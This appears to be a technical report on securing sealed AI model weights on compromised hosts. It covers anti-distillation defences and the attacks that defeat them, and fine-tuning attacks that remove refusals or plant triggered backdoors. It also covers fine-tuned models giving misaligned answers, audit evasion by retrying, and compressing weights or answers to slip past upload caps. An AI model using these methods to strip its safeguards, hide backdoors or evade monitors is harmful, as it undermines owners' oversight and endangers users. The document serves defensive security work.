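In June 2026, Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment on 5,231 GSM8K problems with the same models, a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. This time, they let the attacker do more than train on the raw answers.

They began by deleting repeated characters, lines and phrases from the answers, which takes a simple program and no further queries. This cleanup raised the student's accuracy above its level before distillation at every setting they examined up to 0.107. They then had GPT-4o mini mark the remaining nonsense for deletion, which weakened the defence further, so that it lowered the student's accuracy by only about as much as the teacher's.

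In the next test, the attacker resent any prompt that had produced a wrong answer. With the total fixed at 5,231 queries, this made little difference, because each repeat used up a query that could have gone to a new problem. With twice as many queries, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings.

The defence can't make an attacker repeat queries without making honest users do the same, because they also have to retry when it causes a mistake. For the stronger settings, the attacker was therefore allowed the average number of attempts that an honest user would need to get a correct answer. At the higher settings, this was enough for the student to recover almost completely.

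In the final test, the attacker could also write the first word of each answer, a feature called prefilling. Starting every answer with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points. With enough queries, the student then recovered almost completely at every setting up to 0.107. Adding this word made the teacher's next tokens more predictable, so the defence had fewer uncertain tokens to change.

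The module has to add the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and treat everything from the host as the user's text. If the host's software assembles the full token sequence instead, the intruder can put a word after the last marker and so begin the model's answer. Removing prefilling from the customer interface, as Anthropic did, doesn't prevent this.

Javaheri and colleagues then tested what happens if the attacker continues with reinforcement learning. Their September 2026 paper gives two students' average percentage scores on three sets of mathematics problems. The low and mild settings cut the teacher's accuracy by 10 and 30 percent of its normal value, respectively.

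| Answers used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B after distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B after reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B after distillation | Llama-3.2-3B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 (untrained) | 40.3 | 12.1 (untrained) | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, low setting | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, mild setting | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |

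For the smaller Qwen student, the defence's effect disappeared after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence breaks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Reinforcement learning alone reached 40.3 percent (first row), so even unaltered answers had added almost nothing, and the defence had little benefit to remove.

The Llama student is a better test because distillation did help it, by 3.6 points. With altered answers, it scored below the student that had no distillation. The defence worked in this case, although Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. An attacker who cleaned the answers first would probably have done better. Javaheri and colleagues also doubt that any provider would accept even the 10 percent loss in accuracy. That doubt is reasonable for a model on general sale, because it faces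 competition, but the owner of a restricted model might accept a larger loss.

### Adding noise to the scores

Some sealed models have to return scores, such as a classifier that gives a probability for each label. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to such a model's logits before it answers. The same amount of noise affects models very differently, so the method measures noise relative to the typical gap between a model's two highest logits. The provider can then choose how much accuracy the model should keep, and the method computes how much noise to add. Across eight language models, accuracy differed from the target by an average of 1.4 percent.

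The distillation test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 teacher that normally scored 72.0 percent. The attacker sent 12,042 questions and trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, the students, on the teacher's scores for each option. The last three columns give the students' accuracy, in percent, when the teacher kept 95, 85 or 75 percent of its normal accuracy.

| Student | Before distillation | No noise | Teacher keeps 95% | Teacher keeps 85% | Teacher keeps 75% |
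|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| 3 billion weights | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

At the strongest setting, the two larger students gained nothing, which is unsurprising because the teacher then scored only 53.1 percent, less than either student had scored before the attack. At the mildest setting, which honest users might tolerate, both students kept most or all of their gain.

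Wang and colleagues intend the noise only for accounts that a provider already suspects, so that other customers get normal service. An intruder on the host has no such account, so the module would have to add the noise to everyone's answers.

The noise has an average of zero, so an attacker can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If the noise has variance σ², the average of M answers has variance σ²/M. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the M answers can guarantee a smaller error. They tried the attack on an image classifier that kept 75 percent of its accuracy. The student reached 50.0 percent with one query per image, 56.9 percent with four, and 60.4 percent with 16, almost the same as the 60.5 percent it reached without noise.

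The module can make exact repeats useless by deriving the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. With this change, 16 queries per image left the student at 50.3 percent. The attacker can still get fresh noise by altering each input slightly. This takes more work but is probably not very hard, especially with text, where a program can paraphrase a question.

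### Raising the number of queries

None of these methods prevents copying, but some make it take more queries. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without making any single customer's answers worse. A model that picks tokens at random starts from a number called a seed. The method derives the seed from the prompt's topic and the number of prompts the account has already sent on that topic. One account never gets the same seed twice on a topic, but different accounts get the same seed for their first prompt on it. An attacker with many accounts therefore collects many near-duplicate answers. A Llama student model with 8 billion weights started at 43.6 percent on GSM8K and reached 62.7 percent after distillation, compared with 73.4 percent without the method.

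The method works well against the fraudulent account networks that Anthropic described. It does little against an intruder on a host, who can send every request under one name. If the host keeps the counters, the intruder can also change them.

Increasing the number of queries needed to copy a model helps only if something limits how many the intruder can send. If copying a model requires 150,000 answers and the module allows 10,000 a day, the intruder needs 15 days. A defence that doubles the number of queries extends this to 30 days, still less than the 49 days for which Adobe's intruders went undetected. A sixteenfold increase would extend it to 240 days, giving the owner a much better chance of finding the intruder first. But the sixteenfold figure comes from an image classifier that had lost a quarter of its accuracy, and Wang and colleagues do not claim a minimum number of queries for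 copying a whole model.

The limit also has to leave room for honest users. If antidistillation sampling makes them send twice as many requests, the owner has to double the limit, and the intruder again needs only 15 days. If customers' prompts are readable on the host, the intruder can also collect their retries. Releasing only text avoids this problem, because people who want only text need no extra requests, while an attacker who wants the probabilities needs thousands of times as many. It is the only measure here that every owner of a sealed language model should adopt. Owners should also withhold the model's reasoning when users can do without it. Antidistillation sampling and added noise are worth considering only for a model whose owner fears copying more than wrong answers.

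## Changing the model through a sealed fine-tuning service

A hospital that runs a sealed model may want it to write discharge letters in the hospital's own format. The model's owner can offer this without releasing the weights by adding a command that fine-tunes the model on the hospital's examples inside the sealed module, but an intruder on the host can also send that command.

### What the command takes in and returns

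Commercial fine-tuning services already look like this to their customers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes one where a customer uploads a file of prompts with the desired answers, picks a model to start from and adjusts settings such as the number of passes through the file. Training takes minutes or hours. The customer then gets a model name beginning with "ft:" to use in later requests, but OpenAI keeps the changed weights. OpenAI also reports how well the model predicts the examples and keeps usable copies, called checkpoints, from the last three passes.

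In a sealed version, the host would pass the file and settings to the module. The module would train the model and return a handle, which is a name like the one OpenAI returns, along with any measurements the owner allows.

The module doesn't need to store a complete new model for each customer. A common method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the changed matrix is

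W′ = W + sBA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, −1), then r is 1 and BA has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Training changes only A and B.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) used a rank of 32 and a scaling factor of 64/√32, or about 11.3. If W is 8,192 × 8,192, it holds about 67 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for it holds 32 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 524,288 numbers, which is 128 times fewer. For a model with 320 such matrices, the whole adapter would have 168 million numbers, or about 336 megabytes at two bytes each. A terabyte of storage could hold nearly 3,000 such adapters, all using the same base weights.

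### What an intruder could change

An intruder could use the fine-tuning command to stop the model from refusing requests, just as someone who had stolen the weights could. They can also collect the model's answers to requests it used to refuse and use them to train a student model, which they will still have after losing access.

The intruder could also specialise the model for a task of their own, such as finding flaws in one company's software. Other customers might never notice either change, because the intruder can make it in an adapter that nobody else uses.

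A different attack is to plant behaviour that later affects other users, such as writing insecure code for one company's programmers. Security specialists call this an attack on integrity, meaning that the system no longer does what its owner intended. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it, because the module can change weights that the intruder has never seen. If a customer's training file crosses the host in readable form, the intruder can add examples to it without starting a job of their own.

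### How little data removes refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can accidentally undo a model's refusals, even if the training examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and later studies as evidence that 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion weights each. Both complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, on code or on judging the tone of sentences, and adding harmful examples made the problem worse.

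Guo, Xu and colleagues lowered average safety scores by about 50 percentage points across 16 models in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), although they trained the three commercial models on a larger dataset. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), training on openly harmful examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests from 1.5 percent to nearly 100 percent within 20 passes through the dataset. Four published defences slowed this considerably, but none stopped it.

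Most of this evidence comes from open models much smaller than the ones an owner would seal. A leading model may retain its refusals better, but an owner should test that before offering the command.

### How much data specialising takes

OpenAI requires at least 10 examples for fine-tuning and reports improvements with 50 to 100. A larger set of examples can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks.

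An intruder may be able to fine-tune the model without writing any example answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a procedure for scoring answers. The service has the model try each prompt several times, then adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. This suits any task whose results a program can check, including many hacking tasks.

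Specialising is probably the least worrying of the three aims if the sealed model is a leading one. Such a model can already do most of what an intruder wants when it doesn't refuse, and a good prompt may achieve as much as fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley and colleagues also asked their fine-tuned GPT-4o questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as those that offered violent advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

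The broad misbehaviour did not appear when Betley and colleagues changed each training prompt so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. They suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples. The effect is also separate from the loss of refusals, because the model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. An owner who tests only for refusals could therefore approve such a model.

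Models differ greatly in how much fine-tuning increases their misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and scores had no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability rather than a greater tendency to misbehave, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's score may be low because the adapters changed only some of the components in 48 of its 64 layers, so it could still be vulnerable to another training method.

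An operator will soon withdraw a model that praises dictators to every customer, so an intruder who wants to remain undetected would do better with a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Betley and colleagues found they could tie the broad misbehaviour to such a trigger.

### Backdoors from a fixed number of examples

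Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few bad examples can still take effect in a very large training set. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

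An intruder on a sealed model's host can only fine-tune the model, so another of the paper's experiments is more relevant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. How often the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's ordinary customer interface. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data.

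A customer with a huge training file is therefore no safer from tampering than one with a small file, and may be less safe because nobody will read it all. However, Souly and colleagues caution that they planted only simple behaviours. A backdoor that makes a model sabotage one project over many steps might take far more data.

### Why a cap on jobs gives little protection

A cap on requests slows copying, but an intruder who wants to change a model may need only one accepted job. A limit of one job a month would still have allowed every attack described above, and it would annoy developers who need several tries to get their settings right.

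Limiting the number of examples doesn't work either. Honest customers begin to benefit at 50 to 100 examples, and 100 may already be enough to damage the model's refusals. Limiting the number of training passes would help somewhat, because *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that safety declined steadily as training went on. But accuracy on the customer's task kept rising, so the limit would leave honest customers with a less accurate model.

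An owner therefore has to control which changes the module accepts. The main options differ in how much they leave open to an intruder:

| Design | What an intruder can still do | What it costs legitimate developers |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once weights and no training command | Run the model as it is | All fine-tuning; they can only write better prompts |
| Frozen base weights with separately signed adapters | Change the model through any adapter they can get signed | A wait for the signature |
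| Tests inside the seal before activation | Use a harmful adapter that passes | Computing time, and the rejection of some harmless adapters |
| Adapters confined to the requester | Keep an altered model for themselves, or tamper with a customer's own file | Extra steps to share an adapter between teams |
| Approval by several people | Deceive the approvers, or tamper with the file before they see it | Staff time and delay |

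### Giving up the training command

An inference-only version of the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose would keep the weights in a write-once store, so nobody could change the model. Owners may therefore have to replace the device to correct a fault in the weights.

OpenAI is already giving up most of its fine-tuning business, although it does not cite security as a reason. According to its schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the self-serve service on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer asked whether the money they had spent fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired that model.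 OpenAI has since announced that it will retire the model on 14 January 2027.

For a restricted model with dangerous abilities, leaving the command out is best unless customers strongly need it. General models now follow instructions well enough that many customers can manage with prompts.

### Signing adapters

An owner who does offer fine-tuning can still keep the base weights in a write-once store and put the adapters in a separate, rewritable one. The module loads an adapter only if it has a valid signature. The write-once store completely protects the base weights from changes, but how well the signatures protect the adapters depends on who signs them. If the module automatically signs everything it trains, an intruder's adapter gets a valid signature, just as the malware did at Adobe. Signing has to follow a check that the host can't skip or fake.

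*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for security level 5, requires all code that runs near the weights to pass tests and be signed. An adapter is data rather than code, so an owner could follow that rule and still load unsigned adapters. The draft does treat poisoned inputs as a threat. It requires organisations to hold outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening won't stop a sophisticated adversary.

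### Testing the data and the changed model

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks for GPT-4o and other models of that generation. The first scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. The second simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks its release if too many answers fall into those categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. The checks are worth having, but an adapter that makes a model better at breaking into networks might pass both, because hacking isn't one of the categories.

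Scanning the file is the weaker check, since harmless examples can remove refusals too. Lists of numbers are even harder to catch, because no reader or filter would object to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

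Testing the changed model is better but can also fail. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code, the models gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but a larger test found a clear increase in discrimination. Backdoors are even harder to find. If the trigger is four random words from a list of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and a tester who can only ask questions won't guess the right one.

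A tester inside the seal can also look at the training examples and compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an AI agent. They ran more than 1,400 audits on eight known attacks that basic content screening misses and five harmless fine-tuned models. The agent caught 56.2 percent of the attacks at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless cases. At that rate, a service handling 1,000 harmless jobs a month would get about ten false alarms, few enough for its staff to review by hand.

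Missing 43.8 percent of attacks is a serious weakness if the intruder can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 43.8 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 percent of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 94 percent of the time. A cap on jobs does help here, especially if one failed audit suspends all fine-tuning until someone investigates. The module has to enforce the suspension, because the intruder can delete anything the host records.

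The module can also restrict the training itself. SafeLoRA, a method described in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), compares a model's weights with those of a version that lacks safety training. It uses the difference to work out which directions of change preserve safety, and corrects adapters that stray too far from them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of directions in the model's internal activity during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7 percent to zero. Neither result shows that the method would stop a backdoor, so an owner would still need the audit.

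### Confinement and approval

Restricting an adapter to the customer who requested it protects everyone else from it. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* includes commands for granting and removing permission to use individual checkpoints. On a compromised host, the module has to check these permissions itself, because otherwise the intruder can replace the handle in another customer's request with the handle of a poisoned adapter.

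Confinement doesn't protect a customer if the intruder alters that customer's own training file. If all the hospital's doctors use the same adapter, one poisoned file affects them all. The hospital can prevent tampering on the host by encrypting the file on an uncompromised computer and sending it directly to the module.

Requiring several people to approve each fine-tuning job is practical because jobs are rare. Thiergart and colleagues ask for two people to authorise privileged operations, particularly those that involve the protected models. The module can enforce such a rule by requiring signatures from keys kept off the host.

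The approvers can't be expected to judge every example. At ten seconds each, reading 6,000 examples would take nearly 17 hours, and a subtle flaw in a program takes longer than ten seconds to spot. But they can confirm that their organisation asked for the job and that the file's digest matches the one its own team prepared. This would stop an intruder from starting jobs in the hospital's name or changing its file on the way. As at Bybit, the check works only if the approvers see these details on a device the intruder doesn't control. Approval would delay the job by perhaps a day, which is acceptable for something a customer may run a few times a year.

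### Undoing a bad update

If the base weights are frozen, the owner can undo a bad update by withdrawing the adapter, which leaves the original model intact and other customers' adapters working. If the service has merged the change into the base weights, the owner has to restore a clean copy and may have to take the model out of service in the meantime.

A backdoor in one adapter may carry over to any adapter trained from it. OpenAI, for example, lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from a model they have already fine-tuned. The module should record which adapter each new one came from, so that the owner can withdraw a bad adapter and those derived from it together. It also has to keep a list of withdrawn adapters, or the intruder can load an old copy whose signature is still valid.

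Further training on clean examples does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the trigger worked less often, but the decline was slow and depended on how they had planted the backdoor.

Withdrawing an adapter also doesn't fix what the model has already produced with it. If a poisoned model wrote 1,000 pieces of code a day and went undetected for 49 days, as Adobe's intruders did, programmers would have 49,000 pieces to check.

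### What metrics and exported adapters reveal

A fine-tuning service can leak information about the base model even if nobody uses the fine-tuned one. OpenAI's service, for example, reports the loss on a test file that the customer supplies. If a sealed module reports a loss of 2.81 for the single token "Sydney", the model gave "Sydney" a probability of e^−2.81, or about 6 percent. Choosing tokens inside the seal was meant to hide that probability. The loss is measured after training, but if an intruder can set the size of the training steps close to zero, the trained model is practically the same as the original.

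The module can prevent most of this by reporting only the average loss over many tokens, rounded to two decimal places. In a file of 10,000 tokens, a change of 1 in one token's loss moves the average by 0.0001, which the rounding usually hides. Developers use the loss mainly to see when a model has begun to memorise its examples, and two decimal places are enough for that.

Exporting adapters in readable form is riskier. In the usual setup, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. After one step of the simplest training method,

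B = −ηsGAᵀ

Here η is the step size, Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and G contains the rate at which the loss changes with each weight in W. G depends on the values flowing through that layer and on the weights of the layers after it. Someone who has both A and B therefore has a measurement from inside the model for every matrix the adapter changes, whereas logits directly reveal only the final matrix. Longer training mixes many such measurements, and it is unclear how much of the base weights anyone could reconstruct from them.

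The owner has little reason to take this risk, because an adapter does nothing without the base weights, which never leave the module. Customers who want a backup can have an encrypted copy, as long as the host can't use another command to decrypt it. Customers also have a reason to prefer an encrypted copy, because an adapter trained on patients' letters may have memorised parts of them.

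## Limits on how much the model can be used

An intruder on the host can bypass a quota at the gateway and reset any count that the host keeps. The owner therefore needs a limit inside the sealed module, which every request has to reach.

### Retry limits on passcodes

Phone makers had to solve a similar problem. A six-digit passcode has only a million possible values, so it protects a phone only if something stops a thief from trying them all. Apple's security guide, quoted in iphonewalle's *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021), describes a separate storage chip that records the number of attempts and the maximum allowed. Only the phone's secure processor can submit guesses, over an encrypted and authenticated connection. After ten wrong guesses on an iPhone, the chip erases the data that the passcode protects, so a thief has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing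 a random six-digit code. Pixel Envy's *Apple’s Platform Security Guide Places Greater Emphasis on Vertical Integration* interprets this design as a response to devices such as GrayKey, which exploit a flaw to get unlimited guesses.

The same weakness arises when a company stores customers' keys on a server. As CircleID (2016) explains, an attacker who hacked an ordinary server could guess without limit, so Apple has HSMs limit the number of guesses. In the recovery service for saved passwords that Apple describes, a cluster of HSMs holds each customer's record. Each HSM independently checks how many attempts the customer has made, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record. An intruder who reset the count on one HSM would gain nothing, because the others would still have the true count.

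Ten attempts at a six-digit code are enough for most honest customers, while someone guessing the code needs about 500,000 on average. A model's honest users may need thousands of answers every day, so a sealed model needs an allowance that refills, not a small fixed number of answers after which it shuts down for good.

### An allowance that refills

The usual method is called a token bucket. The name is older than language models, but one token in the bucket can stand for one token of text. The bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at a steady rate r. Each request uses tokens, and the module refuses any request that needs more tokens than remain in the bucket.

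Suppose an intruder controls the host for a dwell time T. The bucket contains at most B tokens when they arrive and gains at most rT while they are there. It can't go below zero, so they can use no more than B + rT. If they control n modules, each with its own bucket, they can use at most

n(B + rT)

The bound doesn't depend on how cleverly the intruder writes requests or whose name they use.

Suppose a hospital's staff use 5 million tokens a day, all within eight working hours. An hourly cap would have to allow 625,000 tokens an hour, which an intruder could use around the clock. Over 49 days, the time Adobe's intruders went undetected, that comes to 735 million tokens. A bucket with B = 3 million and r = 250,000 an hour serves the same staff. They start the day with 3 million tokens and gain 2 million while they work, and the bucket refills overnight. The intruder's maximum over 49 days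 falls to 3 million + 49 × 6 million = 297 million. An owner should therefore handle busy hours with a large bucket and keep the refill rate close to average demand.

The module also has to count the text it reads against the allowance. If only output counted, an intruder could attack networks many more times on the same allowance, because an AI agent mostly rereads its earlier work. But input takes less of the owner's computing time than output. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), models typically process a prompt three to ten times as fast as they generate text. The owner could count input at a lower rate, just as commercial services charge less for it, but this would also give the intruder more input for the same allowance.

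Finally, the module has to deduct the tokens before it releases the answer. Language models usually send their answers a few words at a time, so an intruder could read nearly all of an answer and then cut the power before the module saved the new count. To prevent this, the module can deduct the maximum length of the answer in advance and refund the unused part at the end. If the power fails in between, the refund is lost.

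### Restored and duplicated counts

A TEE often stores its long-term data encrypted on the host's disk. The intruder can't read or alter the file, but they can copy it while the bucket is full and put the copy back when the bucket is empty. The copy is genuine, so the TEE decrypts it and reads the bucket as full. If the module processes 10,000 tokens a second, it uses up the hospital's 3 million in five minutes. By restoring the file every five minutes, the intruder could use 864 million tokens a day instead of 6 million.

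To prevent this, the module needs some memory that the host can't restore. The simplest kind is a hardware counter that only goes up. Each time the module saves its data, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. On restart, it rejects any file whose value is lower than the counter's. Apple builds a related protection, called anti-replay, into the encrypted memory of its secure processors.

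Permanent memory is slow and wears out with repeated writing, so the module shouldn't update the counter there for every answer. Instead, it can set aside tokens in batches of 100,000, record each whole batch as used in permanent memory, and then track what remains of the batch in ordinary memory. The hospital's module would write to permanent memory about 60 times a day. A power cut would waste at most the rest of one batch.

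The intruder may also try to run several copies of the module at once. A key service that checks only attestation evidence would give every copy the key to the weights. If the intruder has enough hardware to start ten copies, each with a full bucket, n is ten even though the owner believes it is one. The key service therefore has to keep its own record of which devices are running the model, and refuse the key to more devices than the owner has approved.

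### Programs that run only once

Software alone cannot enforce a limit on use, because anyone can copy it before running it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's theoretical paper *One-Time Programs* (2008) works out how little hardware is needed to limit a program to a single run on an input the user chooses.

Their method encrypts the program so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input. Every bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and a small device stores the pair. When the user takes one key, the device erases the other. With a three-bit input, a user who takes the keys for 101 can run the program only on 101, because every other input differs in at least one bit and the key for that bit has been erased. A program that may run a thousand times needs a thousand encrypted copies and a thousand sets of devices.

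This would be completely impractical for a language model, because every run needs a freshly encrypted copy of the entire computation, which can exceed a trillion operations per token. The result is still useful for designers because the devices only have to store two keys and reliably erase one of them. A sealed module already has trusted hardware that runs the whole model, so a protected counter is a small addition.

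### A sealed counter in practice

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a working limit of this kind for small neural networks on cheap microcontrollers, such as the chip in a smart camera. The processor has a Secure World, which holds a small amount of trusted code, and a Normal World for everything else. The paper's design, SHANGRI-LA, runs the model in an isolated area of the Normal World's memory and keeps the usage count and the limit in the Secure World, where malware on the rest of the device can't change them.

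The model's owner authorises a user by signing a message that contains the user's public key and the number of times they may run the model. The user signs each request and numbers it one higher than the last. The Secure World checks that the user hasn't reached the limit, that the request's number is higher than the stored count, and that the signature is valid. An intruder who recorded an earlier request can't reuse it, because its number is now too low. After the run, the Secure World saves the new count before it returns the result. On the test board, the complete system added 0.83 milliseconds to each run, or 0.07 percent.

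If the user's signing key is on the compromised device, the intruder can sign requests too, but still can't exceed the limit. Kiri and colleagues leave the size of that limit to the model's owner.

SHANGRI-LA counts runs, which makes sense for a camera that classifies one image at a time, but a language model would need a different measure because one run could produce a single word or a long report. An intruder could also apparently undo a reduction in the limit, because the owner's signed message contains the user's key, the limit and an identifier for the installed program, but no date or serial number. If the owner lowered the limit from 10,000 runs to 100, an intruder who had kept the earlier message could submit it again to restore the 10,000. The Secure World could prevent this by requiring a higher serial number on each new message.

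### Clocks and signed allowances

A token bucket refills over time, so it needs a clock, unlike SHANGRI-LA's fixed total. If the module gets the time from the host, the intruder can repeatedly move the clock forward a day and collect a day's refill, so the module needs its own timer. This timer can stop when the intruder cuts the power, as long as the bucket doesn't refill while the module is off.

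Alternatively, the owner can refill the bucket remotely. Each morning, the owner's server sends a signed message that specifies the module, a serial number and a token allowance, which is 6 million for the hospital. The module accepts a message only if its serial number is higher than that of the last one it accepted. A new allowance replaces what remains of the old one, so an intruder can't save up several days' worth. If the messages stop, the module stops once it has used up its last allowance, so the hospital would lose the model if its connection to the owner failed for more than a day.

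An allowance that expires at a set time protects against an intruder who holds on to unused tokens, but it also needs the timer. The intruder could delay the expiry by switching the module off. After every restart, the module should send the owner a random number and wait for a new allowance that includes it, since an old allowance would contain the wrong number.

### Limiting the bytes that leave

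An owner can also limit how much data leaves a protected area, without examining individual requests. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that weights are unusually easy to protect this way because they are so large. One of its examples is a future model that takes up 100 terabytes and writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, for a total of 800 trillion tokens. If each token took 0.1 bits after compression, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. The owner could then set a lifetime limit that allowed all the books to leave but not the weights.

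The figure of 0.1 bits per token is optimistic. The essay reports an experiment with small models that got below 1 bit, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 would take further measures. At 1 bit, the books would be as large as the model. The essay gives about a 25 percent chance that such a limit could stop theft over the network fairly cheaply.

The draft standard for security level 5 requires a limit based on this principle. It places the weights and every system with direct access to them in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the outgoing data rate. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. They say this "assumes covered models are substantially larger than required outputs", and they call for other controls if that isn't true.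 The draft lets each organisation set the exact rate.

A cap of 1 megabit per second would allow 10.8 gigabytes out a day, so a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to send. A distillation campaign of 16 million answers, the number Anthropic counted in February, would total 64 gigabytes and take about six days, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and 4 bytes per token. A single answer of 10,000 tokens would take a third of a second.

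Both the weights and the answers can be compressed, which changes these times considerably:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| The same weights, 3 bits each | 375 gigabytes | 35 days |
| The same weights, 1.15 bits each | 144 gigabytes | 13 days |
| 16 million answers, 4 bytes per token | 64 gigabytes | 5.9 days |
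| The same answers, 17 bits per token | 34 gigabytes | 3.1 days |
| The same answers, 1.5 bits per token | 3 gigabytes | 6.7 hours |
| One answer of 10,000 tokens, 4 bytes per token | 40 kilobytes | 0.3 seconds |

The figures for compressed weights come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress weights more than a normal user would, because further training can repair the damage. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair, it scored 54.9 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 56.5 percent before compression. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5 percent to 65.5 percent at about 3 bits per weight and to 48.5 percent at about 1.5, though that model got much less repair training.

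Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress better, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight. At that size, the trillion weights would take little more than a day to extract. Their evidence is that the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed numerically close to the originals, but they didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. The 0.1-bit figure is therefore speculation, and the 13 days in the table are a cautious assumption for a defender to plan with.

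The figures for answers come from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026). If the sender and receiver have the same small language model, the sender can use very short codes for words to which the model assigns high probability. With an adapter trained on similar text, this method reduced real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their uncompressed size, from 17 bits per token to 1.5. An intruder can compress answers this way on the host before sending them out.

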